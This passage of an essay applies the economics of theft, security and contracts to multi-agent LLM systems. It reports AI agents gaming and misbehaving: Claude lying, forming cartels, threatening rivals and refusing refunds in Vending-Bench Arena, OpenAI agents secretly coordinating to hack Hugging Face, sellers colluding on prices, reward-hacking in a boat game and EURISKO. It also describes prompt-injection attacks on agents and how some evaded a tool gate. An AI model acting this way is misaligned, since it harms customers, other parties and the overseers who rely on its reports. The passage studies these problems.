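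The losses under assigned plots therefore came from places that nobody had been told to search, not from less efficient searching. Some may also have come from lost specialization, since the swarm's agents built tools and concentrated on particular types of flaw. Exclusive ownership should do more harm in a project like the game, where the parts have to fit together. Strict respect for claims can do harm even where they don't, as when agents in the simulated clinic refused to move a routine appointment for an urgent patient.

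### Group size, memory, supply and monitoring

Larger groups find it harder to keep the peace by threatening to retaliate. If n identical agents play the repeated contest, a cheat can seize the output of all of them, and the condition for peace becomes

δ ≥ n/(n + 1).

Two agents need a δ of 0.67, ten need 0.91 and a hundred need 0.99. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in simulations, reported in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Three models wrote strategies for games about shared resources, with instructions either to be selfish or to help the group. Simulated users then tended to copy whichever approach earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total payoffs were low. The players could not talk and saw only how many others had cooperated, so they could not single out anyone who cheated. Willis and colleagues compare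 this to AI assistants sharing an online service that limits requests.

Organization can partly offset the effect of group size. In Faulkner and colleagues' experiments, groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents lasted one cycle without leaders and 5.6 of 6 cycles with elected leaders.

Retaliation also requires a shared history. An agent that starts each task with no memory cannot learn from a sanction or recognize a cheat. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes graduated sanctions for agents that maintain a common knowledge base, starting with warnings, then limits on activity, and finally a ban. Agents and their operators can look up an agent's current status. If an agent has no memory and its operator does not respond, the limits do not deter the agent, but they still slow the damage.

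Stored memories could supply the missing history, but agents would then have to govern the memories too. In *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026) describe a working system in which three false entries stayed in an automatic memory file until an audit. They recommend recording who proposed each shared memory, what evidence supported it and who approved it. Their evidence comes from one system with no comparison group. Memory is also not enough for cooperation. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated game in which each could gain by cheating the other, they all settled on the same strategy and cheated at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards.

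Rules that users make themselves work better when following them leaves everyone with enough. Rehm gave groups on the fatal lake a shared treasury of 100 units, which they could distribute only by passing a law. Survival without starvation rose from 2.5 to 27.5 percent, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. Letting agents reason at length before proposing and voting produced the same survival rate, but all of those successful groups had removed members.

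Easy monitoring may matter most, because it lets users respond before a cheat has gained much. A code repository records who changed each file, and a public price list shows at once who has undercut whom. In another Anthropic experiment, three to eight agents sold goods with identical wholesale prices, each instructed to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't communicate directly, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. No outside authority enforced these agreements, and customers paid the higher prices without having a say in the rule.

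## Designing the environment so that taking fails or does not pay

The sellers in Anthropic's price experiment could match one another's prices because the designers had included a public listings board in the simulation. Whoever builds a software environment decides what the agents in it can see and do. A designer can therefore sometimes make theft impossible or unprofitable, while lawmakers can only forbid it.

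This approach is most attractive where punishment works badly, for example with AI agents that are hard to identify and have little to lose. If a theft is impossible, there is no need for penalties, deposits or records of who tried it. Prevention also works on agents that do not weigh gains against losses, such as an agent that has misread its instructions.

Preventing seizure may also change which agents prosper in the long run. *Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) compares biology with markets. Animals can seize what they need, so predators evolve teeth and prey evolve armour. Trees put much of their energy into trunks to reach the light before their neighbours do. Where nobody can seize anything, an agent gets another's goods only by offering something in return, so Miller and Drexler expected productive sellers and wary buyers to prosper. They presented this as a hypothesis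 to test.

### Access rights as property

An ordinary program runs with all the permissions of the person who started it, so a card game could read that person's tax files. Under a different design, a program can act only on objects for which it holds a reference. A reference is a token that both identifies an object and permits its use, and programs cannot forge one. *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) lists the only three ways a program can get a reference: its creator gives it the reference at the start, another program that already has the reference sends it, or the program creates the object itself.

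Programmers began to wall off the data of each part of a large program because the parts kept changing one another's data in unexpected ways. Miller and Drexler argue that, by doing this, computer science reinvented property rights. According to *Comparative Ecology*, such rules would make theft as impossible for a program as outrunning light is for a person.

In the contest model, this design reduces the contestable share, 1 − s, to zero for everything it covers, and it uses very few resources. Grossman and Kim's owners had to build stronger fortifications as weapons became more effective, and in one example they spent two fifths of their wealth on them. If nobody can forge a reference, weapons have zero effectiveness against it, so the owner needs no fortifications.

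References also prevent a subtler kind of taking, which the programmer Norm Hardy described in 1988 as the "confused deputy" problem. A compiler on a shared computer had permission to write to a directory that also held the billing records. A user who had no right to change the billing file gave its name as the place to save some output, and the compiler overwrote the records. If the user had needed to supply a reference to the output file instead of a name, the request would have failed, because the user had no reference to the billing file.

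LLM agents can easily become "confused deputies", programs that an attacker tricks into misusing their authority. They hold their owner's passwords while reading web pages and emails, where an attacker can plant text that an agent mistakes for an instruction. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) puts a gate between the agent and its tools. For each call, the gate checks the request against a policy and issues a signed token that covers one action on one resource, for a short time and a limited number of uses. An agent can pass authority to a helper, but no more than it has itself. The gate also checks where sensitive details came from, and it blocks a payment if the payee's account number appears only in a document that the agent read, and not in the user's request.

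Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the gate on 949 attacked cases in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. The share of successful attacks fell from 33 percent to zero with GPT-5.4, and from 46 to 5 percent with the older GPT-4o. Each check took less than a fifth of a millisecond. The tests cover outsiders who hijack an agent, but the same gate should also stop an agent that decides to steal on its own initiative, as long as the agent cannot get around it. The researchers have not yet tested the gate against attackers who adapt to it.

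A system's security rules constrain only the programs that run on top of it. Miller and Drexler point out that if a secure system runs on an insecure one, programs in the lower layer can ignore its rules and do anything to the layers above. An agent with an administrator's password can do the same.

### Quotas and prices for shared capacity

Protecting each program's files does not protect its share of the processor. Round-robin, a common scheduling method, gives every running process an equal turn. If ten programs run one process each, each program gets 10 percent of the processor. If one program then starts nine more processes, it gets about 53 percent and the others get about 5 percent each. Miller and Drexler describe this as treating the processor as a commons.

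The waste can be large if asking for capacity takes effort. Ten agents who share slots worth 100 in proportion to their requests are in the earlier contest for an outside prize, with m = 1. Each puts in effort worth 9 to receive slots worth 10, so together they use up 90 of the 100. Anthropic's job queue encouraged the same behaviour, although requests there took very little effort.

If each agent instead has a fixed quota of a tenth of the slots, requests beyond its tenth gain it nothing, so it has no reason to send them. Each agent then keeps nearly all of its 10. The quota cuts decisiveness to zero because sending more requests than others no longer raises an agent's share.

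Fixed quotas, however, do not adjust to need. If five of the agents have urgent jobs and the other five have none, half the slots go unused while jobs wait. A price avoids this. Drexler and Miller (1988), in *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, propose auctioning each slice of processor time and charging rent for storage. The highest bidder gets the slice but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose three programs value a slice at 8, 5 and 3, and each bids that amount. The first wins and pays 5. Bidding 6 or 60 would not change what it pays, and bidding 4 would lose it a slice worth 3 more to it than the price. So each program does best to bid what the slice is worth to it, and it need not study its rivals. The losers pay nothing, and the winner's payment goes to the processor's owner instead of being used up.

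Auctioning processor time raises a difficulty peculiar to computers, because a program waiting for the processor is not running and so cannot detect that its bid is too low. Drexler and Miller let bids rise automatically, at a rate the program sets in advance, until the auction accepts them.

Charges can also stop over-use. In the earlier fishery model, n users together fish only as much as a single owner would if each unit of effort carries a charge of

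(A − c)(n − 1)/(2n),

where A is the yield of the first unit of effort and c is its cost. For four users, that is three eighths of A − c. The designer has to know A and c to set it. The users may also dislike the result. If a single owner would make 100, four users without a charge make 64 together. With the charge, the fishery produces the full 100, but 75 goes to whoever collects the money. The users gain only if they get most of it back, in sums that do not depend on how much they fish.

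Miller and Drexler also had in mind a case of taking credit. In the early 1980s, the AI researcher Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program whose rules of thumb invented and rated other rules. Highly rated rules got more processing time. One rule rose to the top rating by listing itself as a creator of rules that had already scored well. Lenat dealt with such problems by freezing some of the rules so that the program could not alter them. Miller and Drexler preferred to make rules pay one another in a currency that the rules could not create. A group of rules that only rewarded its own members would then run out of money, because it still had to pay for processing.

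### One owner, many names

A quota per agent fails if one owner can register as several agents. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people, or about 88 agents per person. Running many agents need not be dishonest, but under equal quotas the owner of 88 would get 88 times the share of an owner with one. Voting has the same weakness. *Comparative Ecology* warns that if every program had one vote, people would immediately create vast numbers of programs just to vote.

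False names can bring back all the waste that the quota removed. Suppose ten owners share the same 100 units of capacity, now divided equally among registered names, and each name takes resources worth 0.1 to set up. Registering names is then a contest with m = 1, just as sending requests was. Each owner sets up 90 names, using resources worth 9 to receive 10. If each name takes ten times as many resources, each owner sets up nine names and still uses 9. Raising the resources required per name therefore does not help until a second name is not worth having. In this example, that happens at about 8.2 per name, which leaves honest owners with less than 2 of their 10. A fee that someone else can use is less wasteful than a requirement that uses up resources, but it is just as hard on honest owners with little money.

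An identity can also cost less than it appears to, because several identities can sometimes share what a defence demands for each one, such as a phone number. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) studies this sharing. Suppose a phone number costs 1.00 and can verify five accounts, and each account needs another 0.10 of work. An account with its own number costs 1.10, but five accounts sharing a number cost 0.30 each. At published prices for phone-verified accounts, cost estimates that ignored sharing were 1.6 to 4.3 times too high. In 2023, Tor, a network that hides its users' identities by passing traffic through volunteers' servers, raised the number of servers it allowed per internet address. Maleki and colleagues calculate that going from two to eight made one kind of attack 8 to 72 percent cheaper, depending on how much an address costs compared with a server.

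One recommendation is to limit how many identities can share a phone number or address, so that one person can't use the same one to register many. Unlike a higher price per number, which everyone would pay, this limit wouldn't raise the price for a person with one account. A family that shares a phone would still lose out.

John Douceur, who introduced the term Sybil attack in 2002, showed that a distributed system with no central authority cannot in general stop one party from posing as many. A quota therefore depends on someone who can tell owners apart, perhaps through the identity binding that Chan and colleagues propose. Telling owners apart requires much less than punishing an agent, because nobody has to prove what the agent did.

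The limit also has to cover the whole task, including any part the agent delegates. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent with permission to buy one item. It passes the job to two helpers that each have their own limit of one, so they buy two. A shared record prevents this if each helper has to reserve the item in the record before buying, and if checking the limit and reserving the item happen in a single step. False names undermine prices less than limits, because an owner who wants 50 slots pays for 50 under any number of names. Bidders can still gain from false names in some auctions that sell several items together.

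### Slowing down a race

Most stock exchanges process messages in the order they arrive, however small the gap between them. Suppose a dealer offers to sell a share at 100, and news then makes it worth 101. Everyone sees the news at the same moment. The dealer sends a message to withdraw the offer, and nine trading firms send messages to accept it. If a firm's message arrives first, the firm gains 1 and the dealer loses 1. If all ten are equally fast, this happens nine times in ten. Dealers cover these losses by quoting worse prices to everybody.

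The race for trading speed is a contest for an outside prize with extremely high decisiveness. When decisiveness (m) is 2 or more, rivals use up the entire prize, however many there are, according to *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021). Traders have spent accordingly. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) mentions a privately built $300 million cable project from 2010 that cut a message's round trip between Chicago and New York by about three thousandths of a second. A faster cable helps its users only until rivals have one too. *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate* describes the profits to be won as roughly constant because the arms race does not compete them away.

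*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes that exchanges collect orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and then process them together in an auction with a single price. If news raises a share's value to about 101 while a dealer is still offering to sell it for less, the dealer almost always has time to withdraw the offer before the auction. If the dealer doesn't, the firms that want the share have to outbid one another until the price reaches about 101, which removes the profit. A firm that is a ten-thousandth of a second faster than its rivals benefits only when news arrives in the last ten-thousandth of a second before an auction, which is one thousandth of the time. Firms therefore compete on price instead of speed, which transfers money to the seller instead of using up resources on faster cables.

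Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill measured these races in a 2022 article. They used London Stock Exchange records that included failed messages, so they could see who lost as well as who won. Each of the hundred largest stocks had about one race a minute. A race typically lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and races made up about a fifth of all trading. The average race was worth only about half the smallest possible price change. But Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year in total across the world's stock markets, and that ending them would reduce the cost of trading by 17 percent.

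The $5 billion is the size of the prize, and the amount wasted competing for it may be smaller. Six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of the wins and losses, so there may be too little competition to use up the whole prize. The world total is also extrapolated from one exchange in 2015. Still, few studies measure a contest of this kind directly, and this one shows that tiny prizes add up when machines can compete for them every minute.

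Exchanges may resist batching. Budish, Robin Lee and John Shim argue that exchanges earn money from selling fast connections and data, which would be worth much less if speed hardly mattered. Batching is also the wrong choice when an earlier result helps others, as in a race to find a treatment or repair a fault. It cannot fix a contest in which agents compete by volume, either. If a job queue collected requests for a tenth of a second and then drew winners at random, an agent could still improve its chances by sending a thousand requests, so the queue would also need a limit per owner or a price.

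### Exchanges that neither side can cheat

Two traders each hold a good that is worth 1 to its owner and 2 to the other. If both deliver, each ends up with 2, and if neither does, each keeps 1. If only one delivers, that trader ends up with nothing and the other has 3. These are the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma in Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *CoopEval*, a comparison of ways to make cooperation worthwhile. Whatever the other trader does, each is better off by 1 if it keeps its own good, so neither delivers and both miss the gain from trade.

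A mediator is a neutral party that carries out an exchange for two traders, so that neither can take the other's good without delivering their own. It announces beforehand that it will swap the goods if both traders hand them over, and that if only one does, it will give that good back. The table shows what a trader ends up with.

| | Other keeps its good | Other delivers directly | Other uses the mediator |
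|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Deliver directly | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Use the mediator | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A trader can still get 3, but only if its partner delivers without protection. Against a partner who uses the mediator, a trader gets 1 by keeping its good and 2 by also using the mediator. Using the mediator is never worse than the alternatives. In the contest model, the mediator makes goods in transit between owners fully secure.

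The mediator should collect its fee only after a successful swap, and the fee can be anything below 1. If the other trader stays away, a trader gets 1 either by using the mediator or by keeping their good. Even a small fee for depositing a good would then make staying away better, and two traders who each expected the other to stay away would never trade.

A binding contract reaches the same result by changing the payoffs. Suppose the contract makes a trader who keeps its good while the other delivers pay the other 1.5. If the other trader delivers, keeping now yields 1.5 instead of 3, less than the 2 from delivering. If the other trader keeps its good, delivering yields 1.5 in compensation, more than the 1 from keeping. Delivering is therefore better in both cases. Unlike a mediator, a contract relies on a penalty, so somebody has to observe who delivered and collect the payment. Tewolde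 and colleagues show that contracts and mediators can each support, as an equilibrium, any outcome that all players prefer to an equilibrium of the original game. In their tests, capable LLM agents cooperated most under these two arrangements.

In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's payment until someone confirms that the goods arrived. If the buyer does the confirming, the buyer can deny receiving the goods and keep both them and the money, so the opportunity to take moves from the seller to the buyer. For digital goods, software can sometimes confirm delivery itself. *Agent TCP/IP* (Muttoni and Zhao, 2025) proposes a protocol in which one AI agent sells another a licence to data or creative work. The buyer records its acceptance of the terms on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can alter, and the data can change hands at the same moment. The paper reports no tests of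 the protocol. A protocol of this kind can ensure that a file arrives but cannot ensure that the buyer won't copy it for others, so Muttoni and Zhao attach terms that a court could enforce.

### Acts that a rule cannot recognise

Software can prevent theft because theft is easy to define as a transfer the owner did not agree to. Fraud is harder to prevent because the victim does agree, but because of a false promise. According to *Comparative Ecology*, eliminating fraud would require understanding every language in which programs can make promises and every condition that would fulfil or break them. In the Emergence World towns, removing the theft tool would have ended the thefts, but it would not have stopped the Claude agents that lied about their balances while asking for gifts.

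Miller and Drexler expected buyers to protect themselves by checking what they bought and consulting services that track sellers' reputations. Today a language model could read a seller's promises and judge whether the seller kept them. But its judgment can be wrong, and a clever seller can try to influence it, so, like a court, it could not rule out cheating entirely.

A clear rule can lose some of its restrictions before it reaches the software that applies it. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential that lets the agent send mail without limiting the content or recipient. The mail service accepts the credential and would deliver anything to anyone. The attacks that still got past Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's gate had similar causes. Some changed a detail that the policy did not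 cover, and others came in through a field that nobody had marked as untrusted. A third group aimed only to make the agent write a certain text, which does not pass through a gate in front of its tools.

### When takers switch methods

Closing off one way of taking may only send takers to another. Suppose that agents in the basic contest model, with R = 100 and m = 1, can take by theft or by fraud, and each puts 50 units into theft and none into fraud. A designer then makes theft impossible. If fraud can take the same output but is only half as effective per unit of effort, each agent puts 50 units into fraud. The effectiveness of both agents' efforts has halved, so the ratio between them, which decides the shares, is unchanged.

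Blocking theft helps the designer only if agents can take less of the output by fraud than they could by theft. If they can defraud one another only of the 40 percent of output that they trade, the rest is safe, and taking falls from 50 to 20 units. So a designer should care more about how much agents can take by the remaining methods than about how inconvenient those methods are.

This conclusion depends on the ratio form. With the same numbers in Hirshleifer's difference form, halving the effectiveness of everyone's effort stops all taking.

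When rules for shared computers have loopholes, people use them. When one cloud provider set a low quota for one type of task, some users ran the same work as another type. A search company reserved machines for users who kept them busy, so some users added pointless loops to their programs. AI agents may get around rules without meaning to. Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent whose purchase request has timed out may try again by splitting the request, changing its details or using a different tool. A system that checks only for exact repeats would not detect that these requests were for the same purchase.

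Designers can forbid everything they have not expressly allowed. This blocks ways of taking that nobody had thought of, but it also blocks unforeseen good acts.

### Blocked work and incomplete contracts

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao measured how much useful work their gate prevents. With no attack under way, GPT-4o completed 79 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks without the gate and 76 with it. GPT-5.4 completed seven fewer with the gate. Under Progent, an older system in which a model writes the policy for each task, GPT-4o completed only 66, often because an agent needed a value that the policy did not cover. Each result comes from a single run, so differences of a few tasks could be chance. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also found that two contradictory rules in one of their own policies prevented any agent from ever deleting a customer's record.

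Zhou and Zhang suggest that agents should look for a plan that fits their existing permissions before asking for more. For example, an agent could summarize records on its own machine instead of sending them to an outside service. This reduces how often the rules block good acts, but they will still block some. If the law punishes break-ins with a fine, Becker's hiker can break into an empty cabin to survive a storm and pay the fine afterwards, but he couldn't get in if the cabin had a perfect lock.

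Nobody can list all such exceptions in advance. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what happens in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why real contracts are almost never complete. People fail to think of some situations and decide that others are not worth writing down. Some facts matter to the parties but cannot be proved in court. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

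Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to the goals that people give AI systems. When OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, the program circled the targets that earned points and never finished the race. The rules of a software environment have the same weakness, because people write them before knowing what the agents will do. A program that carries out a contract automatically would charge the pea farmer for failing to deliver after the hurricane.

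Human contracts work despite their gaps because courts and customs fill them. Parties sometimes leave gaps on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or to let a judge decide once more is known. A designer can also leave gaps and give some person or body the power to reverse a transaction or open a lock. But that power is worth competing for, and parties will put effort into winning decisions, just as litigants spend money on lawyers.

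## Changing the agents instead of the rules

Walls, fines, laws and software gates change what agents gain by acting on their motives, but not the motives themselves. The alternative is to change the motives, so that an agent leaves other people's goods alone even when it could gain by taking them. The best argument for this rests on incomplete contracts. If nobody can write a rule for every situation, self-interested agents will exploit the situations the rules miss. An agent that cares about the other party has less reason to do so.

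### A loss that no contract can remove

*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument formally. In its example, two firms' AI agents build software together. A contract can require both agents to contribute, because anyone can see whether they did. But no contract can enforce hard work if nobody can observe effort.

The table shows one agent's payoffs in a game built to their formulas, once a contract has ruled out contributing nothing.

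| | Other works hard | Other does the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Work hard | 16 | 13 |
| Do the minimum | 18 | 12 |

The pair gets the most, 32 in total, if both work hard. But each could then gain 2 by doing the minimum, so this outcome is not an equilibrium. Self-interested agents can at best sustain a total of 31, with one working hard and the other doing the minimum. Without the contract, neither would contribute and each would get 4.

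In the general version, the world can be in any of several states, and a contract has to treat some of them alike. This does harm when no single set of actions is best in all of those states. The theorem makes the stronger assumption that, whatever rule the designer chooses, there is some chance of a state in which no best outcome is an equilibrium among self-interested agents. Every rule then leaves an expected loss of at least the probability of the rarest state times the smallest shortfall from the best total.

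Most of this conclusion is already in the assumption, and the proof takes only a few lines. The more useful results are the conditions under which the assumption holds. It holds if an agent can cheat without leaving evidence, as with hidden effort, or if the temptation to cheat exceeds the largest penalty or reward the designer can impose, as may happen with an AI agent that has no property to seize. The theorem does not apply where a contract can cover everything that matters. It also does not show that the loss is large, and in the example the loss is only 1 out of 32.

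Huang and colleagues then suppose that each agent maximizes its own payoff plus λ times the group's total. In the example, an agent that stops working hard gains 2 and lowers the total by 1, so both keep working hard if λ is at least 2. At λ = 2, each agent values the other's payoff at two thirds of its own. In general, a large enough λ makes the best outcome an equilibrium in every state, provided the agents can tell which outcome is best. It may not be the only equilibrium, so well-meaning agents can still fail to coordinate.

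### Concern for others in the contest model

Concern for others also reduces appropriation. Suppose each agent in the basic contest model puts weight w on the other's payoff, where 0 is pure selfishness and 1 means valuing both payoffs equally. Agent 1 then maximizes V1 + wV2, which equals

[w + (1 − w)p1] × (2R − g1 − g2).

Taking now gains the agent less, because it already values part of what its rival would have kept. It also loses more, because it minds the rival's share of the lost output. When both agents spend g, the gain from one more unit of taking is (1 − w) × [m/(4g)] × 2(R − g), and the loss is (1 + w)/2. Setting them equal gives

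g = m(1 − w)R / [1 + w + m(1 − w)].

With R = 100, m = 1 and w = 0.5, each agent spends 25 on taking instead of 50 and ends up with 75 instead of 50. With spite (w = −0.5), each spends 75 and ends up with 25.

This is the earlier formula for partial security, with w in place of s. If two identical agents each care half as much about the other as about themselves, they take as little as if half of all output were secure.

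Milchtaich and Zahojay (2023), in *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest*, find a similar result for a prize from outside. When each unit of effort costs the same, effort falls in proportion to 1 − w, and both sides gain. They warn that in some models of competing firms, a little mutual altruism leaves both sides worse off.

### Norms among people

Societies differ widely in how much they spend on weapons, police and prisons, and Skaperdas and Vaidya attribute part of the difference to norms. In their family of division rules, β represents the norm as the weight that arms carry, and spending on arms rises in proportion to β. With a disputed income of 200, half of it secure, each party spends 25 if β = 1 and 5 if β = 0.2. If β = 0, nobody arms because a promise is enough, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a "cross-my-heart" society. A society in constant conflict could still have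 a higher measured GDP than a cross-my-heart society, because GDP includes spending on security.

The less a fight would destroy, the more weight a norm must give to arms in order to last. If a fraction φ of the insecure income survives a fight, and φ is above one half, the weight β must be at least 1 − 2√(φ(1 − φ)). For example, β must be at least 0.4 when a fight would destroy a tenth of that income.

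But the parties in this model are as selfish as any others, and they follow the norm because fighting would leave them worse off. Where fighting would leave them better off, Skaperdas and Vaidya think a peaceful norm is most likely to last in small societies whose members can punish one another. Such a norm resembles the driftwood convention more than a change of motive. So we can't infer that people want less of what others have because their society loses little to conflict.

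### When the other agents are selfish

AI models provide more direct evidence, since different models behaved very differently under the same rules in Emergence World. But some models behaved differently in the mixed town, and Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the population around it.

An owner can choose its own agent's motives but not those of other people's agents. Suppose one agent in the contest model has w = 0.5 and its rival is selfish. The first spends 22 on taking and the second spends 44. The table shows what an owner's agent earns in each case.

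| Own agent | Other agent selfish | Other agent has w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 50 | 89 |
| Has w = 0.5 | 44 | 75 |

Each owner earns more by sending a selfish agent, whatever the other owner does, so the choice of motives is a prisoner's dilemma. But a slight concern for others lowers an agent's earnings very little. Against a selfish rival, an agent with w = 0.1 earns about 0.1 less, and the rival earns about 5 more.

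Concern for others may also die out if more successful types spread. *Altruism and envy in contests* (Konrad, 2004) studies contests in which whoever exerts more effort always wins. Envious agents, who dislike seeing a rival win, fight harder and can invade a population of altruists. The two types can settle into a stable mix in which both earn more than selfish agents would among themselves, but selfish newcomers can invade that mix.

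Current models may start with little concern for others. Huang and colleagues estimated λ from how five models played simple games with no contract and no instruction to be selfish or generous. Four of them, including GPT-5.4, played as if λ were about zero, and the exception was GPT-4o, the oldest of the five. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* also reports that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas. It adds that prompts or training for prosocial behaviour can help when providers and users choose to deploy them. The table above shows why a user might choose not to.

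Cooperative agents might persuade others to cooperate. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *You Only Align Once* that, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma between teams, a single aligned agent can spread cooperation to untrained agents just by talking to them. But Huang and colleagues warn that a single selfish agent can make a group collapse. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) also finds that cooperation under a leader does not withstand adversarial free-riders, and that safeguards meant to protect it can backfire.

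Another defence is to avoid selfish agents. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect one another's source code before working together. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes an experiment by Fu and colleagues that combined reputations with the freedom to cut ties to defectors. Cooperation rose from 19 to 85 percent. Inspection, reputation and exclusion are institutions, so even well-meaning agents need some rules to protect them from selfish ones.

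### What training teaches

Training can also make an agent more exploitative. In Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, says that Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to withstand adversarial agents. When Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

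This is good evidence that motives matter and that developers can change them in either direction, because Claude's behaviour changed in the same kind of test. But it is not a controlled experiment, since a new model usually differs from its predecessors in other ways. A cooperative agent also needs some resistance to exploitation to survive among selfish ones, but training for that resistance may have helped teach Claude to exploit others.

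Training agents to cooperate has its own risks. Anderson describes OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company, Hugging Face, and reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrating agent was an important reason they deferred to one another. Agents that care only about their own group may also take more from outsiders. For example, the sellers in Anthropic's price experiment raised one another's profits at their customers' expense. A developer who wants an agent to care about others therefore has to decide whom it should care about.

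In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) object to the entire usual approach to training agents. Developers train agents as if the world were a fixed source of feedback, but deploying an agent changes how the world responds to it. They argue that even an extremely capable system trained this way is unlikely to cooperate.

### Varying motives and rules together

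To separate the effects of motives and institutions, Huang and colleagues varied both. They told agents to maximize their own payoff, told them to maximize the group's, or gave them neither instruction. The agents played with no contract, with an agreement that nobody enforced, or with one that software enforced. The table shows how often pairs reached the best outcome in a prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort, averaged over the five models.

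| Instruction | No contract | Unenforced agreement | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize own payoff | 0% | 10% | 39% |
| Neither | 9% | 89% | 87% |
| Maximize group payoff | 99.5% | 100% | 99.9% |

The top and bottom rows support the theory. Agents that served the group did not need a contract, and an enforced contract could not make up for selfish instructions. When effort was not hidden, the gap between selfish and group-minded agents under enforced contracts shrank from about 60 percentage points to 16, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. The table exaggerates the loss, however, because it counts a near miss as a complete failure. Selfish agents under enforced contracts still earned 63 percent of what group-minded agents earned without a contract.

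The middle row is evidence that institutions matter. Agents with neither instruction rarely reached the best outcome without a contract but usually did with one, even if nobody enforced it. Unenforced contracts may have worked partly because the prompt for them included an instruction to honour commitments. The relative importance of motives and rules therefore depends on which agents one starts with.

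In a version of the GovSim fishing game, changing the agents' goals raised the catch more than contracts did. Groups of five agents told to maximize the group's catch landed about 120 tons more than groups of five selfish agents. When fish multiplied at a fixed rate, a group could catch at most 600 tons in the year. Unenforced agreements added about 30 tons. Enforced agreements did not increase the catch, because agents often set limits far too low and seldom revised them.

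Huang and colleagues, though, changed the agents' instructions rather than their training. They also told the group-minded fishers that each would receive the whole group's catch as a reward. A selfish agent that believed this would also show restraint, so the fishing game tests a change in incentives as much as in motives.

They also held the contract fixed and varied only what agents believed about it. In the simple games, Grok-4.1-Fast broke the contract in 4 percent of its decisions when told it would be enforced, and in 27 percent when told it would not. The model and its motives were the same in both cases, so the difference shows the effect of expected enforcement.

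A better experiment would train two versions of one model, with and without competitive training, and test them under several levels of security and enforcement, both in separate groups and mixed together. Secure property could make up for competitive training if the versions differed only where agents gained by taking, but not if they differed under every rule. The agents would also need a way to take what others had made, which the effort game and the shared lake both lack.

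## Does security move people from taking to making?

Every institution described so far rests on the assumption that people produce more and take less when their claims are safer. Economists have tested this in experiments in which people can take as well as produce, varying how safe their output is. Researchers and governments have also changed how secure people's claims to real farms and houses are.

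That assumption combines three effects. People may put less effort into taking because it gains them less. Owners may put less effort into guarding. Owners may also invest more, for example by planting a better crop, because they expect to keep the result. These effects need not occur together. In the earlier grain store example, a wall of 40 ended theft but increased guarding, using two fifths of the owner's wealth.

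### Predators and producers in the laboratory

The simplest experiments put people in pairs. In one by Yvonne Durham, Jack Hirshleifer and Vernon Smith (1998), each person divided an endowment between production and appropriation, much as in the basic contest model. Duffy and Kim (2003) report in *Anarchy in the Laboratory* that people produced less when the rules made appropriation more effective. In Anderton and Carter's predator-prey experiment, people alternated between defending and attacking in one-off encounters. The defender divided resources between production and defence, and the attacker saw this choice before deciding how much to prey. As reported earlier, people's choices moved towards the predicted levels.

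Duffy and Kim studied larger groups, in which ten students played 30 rounds. In each round, every student chose to be a predator or a producer. Predators spent all their time taking, while producers divided theirs between production and defence. The instructions used neutral labels such as "Type A", so the word "theft" could not affect students' choices. A unit of predation counted 3.4 times as much as a unit of defence.

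Theory predicts that seven of the ten will prey on the other three, who will spend 70 percent of their time on defence. Each predator then earns $0.60 a round and each producer $0.41. Three groups played under these rules. Three other groups had an eleventh student who acted as a government, a laboratory version of Grossman's state that serves producers. At the start of each round, this student set the share of time that all producers had to spend on defence, and then earned the same as a producer. In theory, the government should choose 80 percent, which makes predation less profitable than production. Everyone would then produce and earn $1.20.

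The table shows how the ten students divided their time in the last ten rounds. One unit is one person's whole time, and the observed figures come from multiplying each session's averages.

| | Taking | Guarding | Producing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No government, predicted | 7.0 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| No government, observed | 7.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Government, predicted | 0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Government, observed | 0.6 | 7.5 | 2.0 |

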